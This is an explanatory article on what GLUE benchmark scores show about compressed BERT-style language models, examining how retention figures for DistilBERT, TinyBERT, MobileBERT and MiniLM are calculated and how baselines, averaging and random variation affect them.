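# What GLUE scores show about language understanding in compressed language models

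## GLUE, model compression and the claim of retained understanding

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a set of nine tests of how well a computer program handles English sentences. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in 2018, and it soon became the usual way to evaluate language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. A model's GLUE score is the unweighted average of its scores on the nine tests.

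Model compression turns a large neural network into one that is smaller or needs less computation but does nearly the same job. Companies compress models to run them on phones or to serve more requests with the same hardware. For BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and its relatives, GLUE became the standard test of whether a compressed version still worked. "DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT" (2019) reported that its compressed model kept 97% of BERT's language understanding, a figure that comes from dividing DistilBERT's GLUE score by BERT's. How well that ratio supports a claim about understanding depends first on what GLUE tests.

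### The nine tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the GLUE suite from datasets that researchers already knew and considered hard. In each task, the model reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a label or, in one task, a number. The examples below come from Google's paper on the T5 model, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which reprints one from each dataset.

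Two tasks use single sentences. In CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, the model decides whether a sentence from the linguistics literature is grammatical English. For example, "John made Bill master of himself" counts as acceptable. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

Three tasks are about similarity of meaning. MRPC pairs sentences from news stories, and QQP pairs questions from the website Quora. In both, the model decides whether the two mean the same thing. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale that goes up to 5. Human raters gave 3.25 to the pair "Representatives for Puretunes could not immediately be reached for comment Wednesday" and "Puretunes representatives could not be located Thursday to comment on the suit".

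The other four tasks are about inference, that is, whether one sentence follows from another. An RTE example gives a passage about the 1991 census, in which some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. The second sentence is "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants". It doesn't follow, although its number and both its nouns occur in the passage. MNLI is a much larger dataset of the same type with a third label for contradiction, and it draws on ten kinds of text, including fiction and transcribed speech. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. WNLI turns on pronouns: given that the city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence, does it follow that the demonstrators feared violence? (No, the councilmen did.)

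The sizes below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They differ slightly from the counts in the 2018 GLUE paper, which lists 634 training examples for WNLI. The last column shows the test-set scores of the basic version of BERT, as reported in the paper that introduced it, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Development examples | GLUE metric | BERT-base |
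|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | grammatical or not | 8,551 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation | 52.1 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative | 67,349 | 872 | accuracy | 93.5 |
| MRPC | same meaning or not | 3,668 | 408 | accuracy and F1 | 88.9 (F1) |
| STS-B | degree of similarity | 5,749 | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 85.8 (Spearman) |
| QQP | same question or not | 363,846 | 40,430 | accuracy and F1 | 71.2 (F1) |
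| MNLI | follows, contradicts or neither | 392,702 | 9,815 and 9,832 | accuracy | 84.6 and 83.4 |
| QNLI | contains the answer or not | 104,743 | 5,463 | accuracy | 90.5 |
| RTE | follows or not | 2,490 | 277 | accuracy | 66.4 |
| WNLI | follows or not | 635 | 71 | accuracy | left out |

Development examples are labelled examples that researchers hold back from training and can score themselves. To get test scores, they have to upload their model's answers to the GLUE website, which limits each user to two submissions a day, so many papers report only development scores.

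The metrics have different zero points. Accuracy is the share of right answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the pairs a model calls equivalent really are) and recall (how many of the equivalent pairs it finds). About 68% of MRPC pairs are equivalent, so a program that answers "equivalent" every time gets 68% accuracy and an F1 of roughly 81. The same trick on CoLA gets 0. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which for true and false positives and negatives is

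(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

and which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. GLUE papers multiply it by 100 and put it next to the accuracies. In the 2018 baselines, a model that simply averaged word vectors, and so ignored word order, scored 80.0 on SST-2 and 0.0 on CoLA.

### The average

The GLUE website averages the metrics within each task, then takes the unweighted mean over tasks (the macro-average), so RTE counts as much as MNLI. One more correct answer raises the overall score by about 0.08 points on WNLI, which has 146 test items, but by only about 0.0006 points on MNLI, which has nearly 20,000.

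WNLI is also broken because its training and development sets share some sentences with opposite labels. A model that memorises the training data therefore gets the development data wrong, and one of the 2018 baselines scored 9.9% on it. On the test set, no baseline beat always answering "does not follow", which is right 65.1% of the time. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their average, and researchers still do in 2026.

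Small choices like that change the average GLUE score. Devlin and colleagues report an average of 79.6 for BERT-base, which they get only by counting the two halves of the MNLI test (one with the same kinds of text as the training data, one with different kinds) as separate tasks. If MNLI is counted once, the average is about 79. For BERT-large, the bigger version, their table lists 82.1, while the official leaderboard listed 80.5. That difference is as large as many of the losses that compression papers report, so an average from one paper is a poor baseline for a compressed model in another.

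### Why GLUE includes small datasets

Wang and colleagues mixed huge datasets with tiny ones so that good performance would require knowledge that carries over between tasks. A model might learn MNLI from its 393,000 labelled pairs alone, but it can hardly learn English from the 2,490 pairs in RTE, so it must get most of the knowledge it needs from other data. They expected the data-scarce tasks to make separate models, each trained from scratch on one task, uncompetitive.

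Their own baselines mostly fit the argument. Their best type of network averaged 66.5 when they trained a separate copy for each task and 70.0 when they trained one on all tasks together. RTE rose from 50.4 to 58.9, and the Pearson correlation on STS-B from 55.5 to 74.2, while MNLI, which had plenty of data of its own, fell from 76.9 to 74.1. (CoLA, also fairly small, slipped from 35.0 to 33.6.)

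If the argument is right, a compressed model that has lost general knowledge of English should show the loss on the small tasks first. But later practice has weakened the argument. For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) starts from a model already trained on MNLI, a custom that goes back to RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The model has then trained on MNLI's 393,000 pairs before it reaches RTE, so RTE is no longer really a data-scarce task.

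Park and colleagues also took a finished model and trained it further to spot words that another network had swapped into a text. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. Spotting a swapped word is close to spotting an ungrammatical sentence, and they conclude that CoLA reflects the form of a model's earlier training more than its general quality. A large CoLA drop after compression could likewise reflect the loss of a quite specific ability.

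### The diagnostic set

GLUE also includes about 1,100 inference examples that don't count toward the average. Wang and colleagues wrote them by hand and tagged each with the linguistic phenomena it involves, such as double negation or the scope of "all". Each example is a pair of sentences that share most of their words. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. Models are trained on MNLI and then tested on these examples without further training.

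A check for giveaways in the examples used simple classifiers trained to label each pair from its second sentence alone. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to chance for three labels. On the set's scale, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, human experts scored 80 and the best 2018 baseline scored 28.

GLUE's diagnostic set seems to be the part of the benchmark that can tell us most about understanding. Wang and colleagues handpicked its phenomena, and they do not expect the results to reflect overall performance or how a model will do in applications. They recommend using the set to compare models with one another, and advise against comparing one category of phenomena with another. A compression study could use the set as they intended by comparing a compressed model with its original.

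### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT learns in two stages. During the first, pre-training, it reads about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random and hides most of them, and the network learns to guess the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. The network stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

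Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to one task using labelled examples. For a two-label task like RTE, Devlin and colleagues add a small output layer of 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, then train all the weights, old and new. They go through the data three times in batches of 32, which makes 234 updates for RTE and about 37,000 for MNLI. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy, so "BERT's GLUE score" is the average of scores from several networks that share a starting point.

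### Pruning, distillation and quantization

*A Survey on Model Compression and Acceleration for Pretrained Language Models* (Xu and McAuley, 2023) covers seven families of methods for making these models smaller or faster. Three of them account for most of the GLUE literature.

Pruning removes parts of a network. The simplest kind deletes the weights closest to zero. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.80, −0.05, 0.30 and −0.02. At 50% sparsity, where half the weights are removed, it keeps 0.80 and 0.30. If all four inputs are 1, the output changes little, from 1.03 to 1.10. If only the second and fourth inputs are 1, the output goes from −0.07 to 0. Pruning single weights is called unstructured pruning, and it speeds up a model only on hardware or software that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole blocks, such as layers. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers holds about 7 million weights,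 so dropping six removes about 42 million, just under 40% of the model. Much of the rest is the vocabulary table.

Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. These outputs carry more information than the labels. For an MNLI pair labeled "follows", the original model might give probabilities of 0.70 for "follows", 0.25 for "neither" and 0.05 for "contradicts", while the small model gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the labels, where p is the original model's probability and q is the small model's. Here it is about 0.028, and training pushes it toward zero. Some methods, such as TinyBERT's, also match the internal states of the two networks.

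Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. BERT-base takes 440 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 110 at 8 bits. Eight bits allow about 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, so a weight of 0.300 rounds to 0.299. Some methods allow only −1, 0 and 1, so the same weight rounds to 0. Many methods simulate the rounding during training so that the network can adjust to it.

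### Keeping and relearning

In most GLUE studies, the compressed model is also trained on each task. DistilBERT's developers compressed the model first and fine-tuned it afterwards. Other methods compress a model that has already learned the task, or prune it while it learns, usually with some training on labelled data during or after compression. The final score therefore reflects both what the model kept and what it could relearn. The relearning may be considerable. Xu and McAuley cite a 2020 study by Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky in which even the worst subnetwork of BERT remained highly trainable.

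Park and colleagues compared a compressed model with one of the same size and design trained from scratch. Their original model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 91.8 on GLUE. A version pruned to 380 million parameters and then distilled scored 90.8, or 98.9% of the original's score. The model trained from scratch scored 90.2, or 98.3%. Such percentages are usually reported as how much a compressed model "retained", but a model that inherited nothing from the original scored almost as high.

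They repeated the comparison with models trained to guess 50% of the words instead of 15%. The distilled and fresh models tied on GLUE at 89.6. On BEIR, a collection of document-search tests, the fresh model scored 47.2 and the distilled one 46.5. These gaps are small and have no error margins, so they are weak evidence, but the ratios near 98% don't depend on them.

### Where GLUE stands in 2026

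Scores on GLUE rose quickly. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, report a best average of 70.0 at launch and 83.9 in May 2019. Their human volunteers, non-experts who saw brief instructions and 20 examples per task, averaged 87.1. The best systems soon passed that level, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, introduced a harder suite because so little room for improvement remained on GLUE.

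GLUE is still used to test BERT's descendants. These models, called encoders, read text but do not write it. They need little computation and are still used for search and for filtering data. Park and colleagues report a score of 91.0 for their best compressed encoder on the development sets of eight tasks. *SHRP* (2025) uses seven GLUE tasks to evaluate a method for pruning encoders, and *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) uses GLUE to show that DistilBERT can shrink by roughly another 35% and stay competitive. *Layer-wise Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) uses GLUE for BERT and other tests for models that generate text. GLUE has mostly fallen out of use for large generative models. The eight benchmarks in *AutoCompress* (2026), for example, cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

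### Three meanings of "keeps its language understanding"

The weakest meaning of "retained understanding" is that the compressed model gets a similar average on the same tests, which a GLUE ratio measures directly. Scores on individual tasks can still change a lot even if the average doesn't. For example, a model can lose 7 points on CoLA, gain 1 on each of seven other tasks, and have the same average as before.

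More often, people use "understanding" to mean similar competence on new data, that is, sentences collected elsewhere or built differently. GLUE includes a little such data. Half of the MNLI test uses kinds of text absent from the training set, and part of the CoLA test comes from different sources, but the average GLUE score combines these results with all the others. A model can do well on familiar data by relying on a shortcut, a surface cue such as word overlap that predicts the label there but may not elsewhere. Xu and McAuley list robustness to unfamiliar data as a separate measure and cite evidence that compressed language models do significantly worse on it.

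In the strictest sense, retained understanding means that the compressed model gives the same answer as the original on every item. Equal scores don't show this. If both models get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, they could agree on every question or disagree on as many as 200, depending on how many of their errors overlap. These disagreements matter when a compressed model replaces the original in a working product, because users will see answers change. Xu and McAuley describe measures called loyalty and fidelity, which compare the two models' predictions regardless of whether they are correct.

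Two models can get the same test score while giving different answers to individual examples, and even models that agree on every test example may differ on new data. A figure like DistilBERT's 97% is therefore direct evidence only that its average score is close to BERT's. Showing that the two models give the same answers, or that the smaller one is competent on other data, requires separate experiments.

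## Published retention scores and how they are calculated

DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and was distilled from BERT-base, which has 110 million. It averages 77.0 on the GLUE development sets, which is 97% of BERT-base's 79.5. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports this ratio as the share of BERT's "language understanding capabilities" that the model retains. The same task scores can give anything from 88% to 98%, depending on which tasks are included, how they are weighted and which score is treated as zero.

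### How DistilBERT learned from BERT

BERT-base has 12 layers and DistilBERT has 6. Sanh and colleagues built DistilBERT by copying every second layer of BERT, then trained it with three combined objectives for about 90 hours on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT.

The main one is to match BERT's guesses about hidden words. Take "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the next word hidden. BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world". Training pushes DistilBERT towards the same probabilities by minimising

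−Σ tᵢ × ln(sᵢ),

where tᵢ is BERT's probability for word i and sᵢ is DistilBERT's. Both models compute their probabilities from raw scores zᵢ with a "temperature" T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature gives unlikely words more probability. If three words have scores of 4, 3 and 0, their probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at T = 1, but 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 at T = 2.

The second objective, also used to train BERT, is to predict the original word where one has been masked. The third trains DistilBERT to produce internal vectors that point in the same direction as BERT's.

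Sanh and colleagues also trained versions of DistilBERT with one part of the method removed. Removing the masked-word prediction objective lowered the GLUE score least. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's layers lowered it by several points, more than the gap between DistilBERT and BERT-base. A good part of DistilBERT's score therefore seems to come from the weights copied from BERT, at least with this amount of training.

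To get the GLUE scores, Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on each task in the ordinary way and reported the median of five runs.

### DistilBERT's scores on each task

The usual way to calculate retention is to divide the compressed model's score, C, by the original's score, O:

raw retention = C / O.

Raw retention, a model's average GLUE score as a percentage of BERT-base's, treats a score of zero as no ability, but on most GLUE tasks it is easy to score well above zero. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) lists the majority-class baseline for every development set, and these baselines average 42. That is 53% of BERT-base's average, so by this measure a program that always gives the most common answer, whatever the sentences are, retains about half of BERT-base's understanding. A GLUE baseline built on ELMo, a slightly older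 language model, averages 68.7, which gives it a raw retention of 86% even though it was not derived from BERT.

Above-chance retention first subtracts the majority-class baseline, B, from both scores:

above-chance retention = (C − B) / (O − B).

On RTE, for example, BERT-base scores 69.3, DistilBERT scores 59.9 and the baseline is 53. Raw retention is 59.9/69.3, or 86%. Above-chance retention is 6.9/16.3, or 42%.

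| Task | Majority-class baseline | BERT-base | DistilBERT | Raw retention | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 91% | 91% |
| SST-2 | 51 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 98% | 97% |
| MRPC | 68 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 99% | 95% |
| STS-B | 2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 98% | 98% |
| QQP | 63 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 99% | 96% |
| MNLI | 35 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 97% | 95% |
| QNLI | 51 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 97% | 94% |
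| RTE | 53 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 86% | 42% |
| WNLI | 56 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 105% | no meaningful value |
| Average of nine | 42 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 97% | 93% |
| Average without WNLI | 40 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 96% | 93% |

The two retention columns and the last row are calculated here from published figures and appear in none of the papers. The model scores come from Sanh and colleagues, with two exceptions, both for BERT-base. Its QNLI score is 91.7, as reported in *MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) and *Distiller* (2021). The other exception is its MNLI score, which Sanh and colleagues print as 86.7, apparently a misprint for 84.7. With 86.7, the row would average 79.7 instead of the printed 79.5, and other papers report scores between 84.1 and 84.5 for BERT-base on the same data.

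WNLI makes DistilBERT look better than it is. BERT-base answers 38 of the 71 development questions correctly and DistilBERT answers 40, the same number as a program that always chooses the most common answer. The two extra correct answers are enough to move DistilBERT's overall raw retention from 96% to 97%. *SqueezeBERT* (2020), which compares small models for phones, notes that all of them predict the most common label on WNLI. Above-chance retention can't be meaningfully calculated for this task because BERT-base scores below the most-common-label baseline.

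In another version of the DistilBERT paper, DistilBERT averages 76.8 and BERT-base 77.6. Raw retention is then 99%, but the abstract still has 97%. BERT-base's WNLI score in that version is 43.7, almost 10 points lower than in the table above.

RTE is DistilBERT's main weakness. It answers 26 fewer of the 277 questions correctly than BERT-base. The 42% is very uncertain with so few questions, but other results also show a large drop. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, submitted both models' answers to the official GLUE website and got RTE test scores of 67.0 for BERT-base and 58.4 for DistilBERT. Tan, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intermediate Layers and Labels Really Necessary?*, applied DistilBERT's method to GLM, a different language model with 110 million parameters. Its RTE score, averaged over three runs, fell from 72.9 to 60.9, which leaves about 40% of the above-chance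 score.

On the seven tasks other than RTE and WNLI, DistilBERT keeps more than 90% of the above-chance score. The MRPC figure is uncertain because Sanh and colleagues don't say whether their MRPC scores are accuracies or F1. Jiao and colleagues list DistilBERT's 87.5 as F1, while the MiniLM paper lists it as accuracy. The table's 95% above-chance retention on MRPC is calculated as if the scores are accuracies. If they are F1, the baseline rises to about 81, and retention drops to about 85%.

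Above-chance retention better measures how much useful performance a compressed model keeps, but it becomes unstable when the original model barely beats the baseline, and it is sensitive to the choice of baseline. DistilBERT's above-chance retention on RTE is 51% when the baseline is 50%, the score expected from a coin toss.

### TinyBERT, MobileBERT and MiniLM

Other compression papers make claims that look comparable with DistilBERT's 97% but rest on different tests and different training.

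| Model | Parameters | Headline claim | GLUE data | Tasks left out | Extra training examples | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 97% of BERT-base | development | none | no | before fine-tuning |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 14.5 million | more than 96.8% of BERT-base | test | WNLI | yes | before and during fine-tuning |
| MobileBERT | 25.3 million | 0.6 points below BERT-base | test | WNLI | no | before fine-tuning |
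| MiniLM, 6 layers | 66 million | more than 99% on "several" GLUE tasks | development | STS-B and WNLI | no | before fine-tuning |

By coincidence, TinyBERT and BERT-base also average 77.0 and 79.5 in Jiao and colleagues' paper, but those are test-set scores that exclude WNLI and count the two halves of MNLI separately. TinyBERT almost matches BERT-base on RTE (66.6 against 67.0) and loses most on CoLA (44.1 against 52.8). DistilBERT averages 76.8 on the same test sets, but it loses more on RTE (58.4) than on CoLA (49.0). Someone who saw only the averages would think the two models had similar abilities.

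TinyBERT also got far more training on the individual tasks. Jiao and colleagues made 20 altered copies of each training example, replacing some of its words with others chosen using BERT or a set of word vectors. For RTE, this added about 50,000 examples to the original 2,500 or so. They then trained TinyBERT to imitate a copy of BERT already fine-tuned on the task, making 20 passes through the enlarged data for most tasks and 50 for CoLA. As far as the paper shows, BERT-base got only ordinary fine-tuning.

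With the full recipe, TinyBERT averaged 75.6 on the development sets of CoLA, MRPC and MNLI. Without the extra examples, the average fell to 68.4 and the CoLA score fell from 50.8 to 29.8. Leaving out the distillation before fine-tuning lowered the average less, to 72.5. Much of TinyBERT's 96.8% retention therefore comes from learning each task intensively from BERT. That result is useful to anyone who wants a small model for one of these tasks, but it is weak evidence that general knowledge of English survived the compression.

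MobileBERT's retention score depends on which model it is compared with. *MobileBERT* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test average of 77.7, which is 99% of BERT-base's 78.3. But MobileBERT was distilled from a different teacher, a modified BERT-large with 293 million parameters. The paper gives development scores for all three models on MNLI, QNLI, MRPC and SST-2, using a slower version of MobileBERT without its speed optimisations. On these four tasks, MobileBERT averages 88.9, BERT-base 88.8 and the teacher 90.4. MobileBERT therefore retains 100% of BERT-base's average but 98% of its teacher's, and the comparison leaves out CoLA and RTE. Sun and colleagues write that MobileBERT "degrades greatly when compared to its teacher". A phone developer choosing between MobileBERT and BERT-base can reasonably use the 99%, but it doesn't measure how much of the teacher's performance was preserved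 in compression.

The claim that MiniLM keeps more than 99% of BERT-base's score applies only to several individual GLUE tasks. MiniLM is trained to imitate the attention mechanism in BERT-base's last layer, which determines how words in the text influence one another. Its developers tested it on seven GLUE tasks, averaging four runs for each. It keeps more than 99% of BERT-base's score on five of them, and on RTE it scores higher than BERT-base, 71.5 to 68.6. On CoLA it scores 49.2 to BERT-base's 58.9, a retention of 84%. Over the seven tasks together, raw retention is between 98% and 99%.

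The same paper shows that a baseline's reported scores can change from one publication to another. It compares MiniLM with a DistilBERT that scores 43.6 on CoLA and 79.0 on MNLI, and credits these figures to Sanh and colleagues. In the table above, DistilBERT scores 51.3 and 82.2. MiniLM easily beats the first pair of scores, but compared with the second pair, it is better on MNLI and worse on CoLA.

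Tan and colleagues avoided these differences by running 25 distillation methods in one set-up, all with GLM as the original model. They tested on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, where the 110-million-parameter GLM averaged 71.7. Compressed to 66 million parameters with either DistilBERT's or MiniLM's method, it averaged 63.8, or 89% of the original score. With TinyBERT's method, it averaged 70.8, or 99%, even without the extra training examples.

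Distilling during fine-tuning therefore seems to have a real advantage, but the comparison puts methods that do all their distillation beforehand at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues allowed 150,000 steps, with batches of 64 text samples, for every method that distils before fine-tuning. MiniLM's developers had used 400,000 steps with batches of 1,024, about 43 times as many samples in all. MiniLM's 89% may mostly reflect its shortened main training stage.

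### What the average does to the scores

GLUE's average counts every task equally, so the smallest tasks can dominate it. DistilBERT loses a total of 25.1 points on the eight tasks other than WNLI. RTE accounts for 9.4 of those points and CoLA for 5.0. Together that is more than half the loss, but the two tasks have only about 1,300 of the roughly 60,000 development examples (counting only the half of MNLI whose genres appear in its training data). Weighting the tasks by number of examples raises raw retention from 96% to 98%. But it also gives two thirds of the weight to pairs of questions from Quora, so the weighted average is hardly a better test of English.

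DistilBERT's above-chance retention also depends on the order of calculation. The 93% figure comes from averaging the scores and then taking the ratio. Calculating retention for each task and then averaging the eight percentages gives 88%, because RTE's low percentage then has the same weight as each of the others.

Retention also depends on the metric used for each task. If a model makes equally many mistakes on each label of a balanced yes-or-no task, its Matthews correlation, the metric for CoLA, is twice its accuracy, minus 1. A loss of 5 accuracy points is then a loss of 10 Matthews points. RTE is nearly balanced, so this formula can roughly convert its scores, to 38.6 for BERT-base and 19.8 for DistilBERT. Rescoring the same RTE answers this way lowers DistilBERT's raw retention over eight tasks from 96% to about 94.5%.

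An average can also hide the complete loss of an ability. *Distiller* includes a compressed model with 4 million parameters that scores 0.0 on CoLA, so by that measure it is no better than guessing at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Its raw retention is still 86%, because it averages 71.8 and BERT-base averages 83.7. Those averages count MRPC and QQP twice, once for accuracy and once for F1, but count CoLA once. If each task counts once, raw retention is 83%.

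Papers also average task scores differently. Jiao and colleagues reprint Sun and colleagues' test scores for a smaller MobileBERT unchanged, but report an average of 77.0 instead of 75.8. That 1.2-point difference is twice the gap between BERT-base and the larger MobileBERT, which scores 0.6 points lower.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, call taking the mean "seriously flawed" when metrics have different scales, and propose a voting method instead. It ranks all the systems on each task, then orders them by the sum of their ranks. Stretching the scale of one metric changes the mean but not these ranks. The result approximates the order that disagrees least with the task rankings, because finding that order exactly is very slow when there are many systems.

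They tried the new rule on 105 systems with GLUE scores. The top three stayed the same, and the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.92, where 1 means identical, so about 96% of all pairs of systems kept their order. Some systems lower down clearly moved, including one that rose from 11th to 8th. The choice of rule matters most when systems have similar scores, as many compressed models do. In Jiao and colleagues' test results, TinyBERT has a higher average than DistilBERT, but each model scores higher on four of the eight tasks if MNLI is counted as one task.

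A ranking can help someone choose between compressed models, but it can't measure how much of the original model's score each one retains. BERT-base beats DistilBERT on every GLUE task except WNLI. Its lead is 1.1 points on QQP and 9.4 on RTE, but a ranking counts each as one win.

### Why researchers used one number

Despite its faults, the average gave researchers a common way to compare very different methods. Without one, each team could have picked the tasks that suited its own model. Colombo and colleagues want to replace the mean, but they still consider shared benchmarks vital for comparing new methods fairly. The GLUE website scored everyone's test answers in the same way, but comparisons were often incomplete. *SqueezeBERT* notes that some papers report only development or only test results, or cover only some of the tasks, but it still includes their results in its tables.

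The average is most useful for comparing models that one team tested under the same conditions. Jiao and colleagues, for example, trained a small BERT from scratch with the same design as the four-layer TinyBERT. It averaged 70.2 on the test set, compared with 77.0 for TinyBERT. Because TinyBERT scored higher on every task, changing the task weights or the units could alter the size of the gap but not which model had the higher average.

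## Random variation in GLUE comparisons

MiniLM scored 2.9 points higher on RTE than BERT-base, the model it was trained to imitate. This means it answered eight more of the 277 questions correctly. Compression probably didn't make the model better at textual inference. BERT-base could have scored higher with different questions or another fine-tuning run on the same data.

GLUE scores vary by chance, mainly because each test set is a limited sample of sentences and because fine-tuning uses random numbers. On the small tasks, either of these can change a score by more than the one- or two-point losses that compression papers report.

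### Sampling error

If a model's true accuracy is p and a test has n independent examples, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model with 65% accuracy on RTE's 277 development examples, the standard error is 2.87 points, so the score is uncertain by about ±5.6 points. For a model with 84% accuracy on MNLI's 9,815 development examples, the range is only ±0.7 points. The official RTE test set has 3,000 examples, which would narrow the RTE range to ±1.7 points.

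This uncertainty makes above-chance retention on RTE almost meaningless for a single model. DistilBERT's score of 59.9 has a margin of error of ±5.8 points. Even if BERT-base's 69.3 were exact, DistilBERT's above-chance retention of 42% could be from about 7% to 78%. Sanh and colleagues took the median of five runs, but that does little to reduce sampling error because every run uses the same 277 questions.

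A comparison between two models is more precise than these ranges suggest, provided that both answer the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the error cancels out. Suppose the original model alone is right on b questions and the compressed model alone is right on c. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of the difference between two models' scores and compare it with the usual calculation, which treats the scores as independent. If two models each have about 50% accuracy and only one of them is right on 10% of items, the usual calculation gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large.

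DistilBERT gets 26 fewer RTE questions right than BERT-base, a loss of 9.4 points. The margin of error depends on how many questions each model alone gets right, which the published scores don't show. If BERT-base alone is right on 43 questions and DistilBERT alone on 17, the margin is 5.4 points. If the counts are 63 and 37, it is 7.0 points. The loss is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

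### The smallest difference each task can detect

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest difference between models that the GLUE test sets can reliably detect. It used the common target of 80% statistical power, which means a test has an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists.

Card and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of items only the first model gets right and c is the number only the second gets right. A large value means that such an uneven split would be unlikely by chance. To estimate power, they assume a true difference in accuracy and a rate of agreement between the models, simulate thousands of test results, and count how often the test finds a significant difference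 in the right direction.

Suppose two models agree on 90% of items and one is truly 2 points better. With 500 items, a significance test detects the difference only about 25% of the time. When it does, the measured difference is on average almost twice the true one, because only unusually large differences reach significance. With 2,000 items, the test detects the difference nearly 80% of the time, and the exaggeration almost disappears.

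Card and colleagues obtained ten strong models' answers to the GLUE tests and fitted a formula that predicts agreement between models from their accuracy. They then calculated the smallest gain over the best score of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. They left out CoLA and STS-B, which aren't scored by accuracy.

| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average gain in papers claiming a new best score |
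|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, different kinds | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 are too small to reliably detect the gains that researchers typically claim. Card and colleagues advise researchers to expand MRPC and SST-2 or retire them. Gains on RTE are easier to detect because its test set is larger and the claimed gains were bigger.

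The table's figures are optimistic for compression studies because weaker models agree with each other less often. For a model that starts from BERT-base's 69.3% on the 277 RTE development questions, the same agreement formula gives a smallest detectable loss of about 9 points. DistilBERT's loss of 9.4 points is just large enough to detect. If a compressed model truly lost 5 points, its developers would probably find no significant difference.

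### Random seeds and failed runs

Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the new output layer and uses the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 10.1 points on CoLA, 6.9 on RTE and 6.1 on MRPC, but only 0.3 on SST-2, which has far more training data. The starting weights and the order of the examples contributed about equally to this variation, even though the output layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

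Scores vary so much between runs that a researcher can raise one considerably by repeating the same training many times and reporting the best result. The best RTE run scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model. On CoLA, the best run scored 67.6, while the highest score in the earlier papers was 62.1. If a compression paper reports the best run of its own model but copies the original model's score from another paper, choosing the best run could by itself hide a substantial drop in performance.

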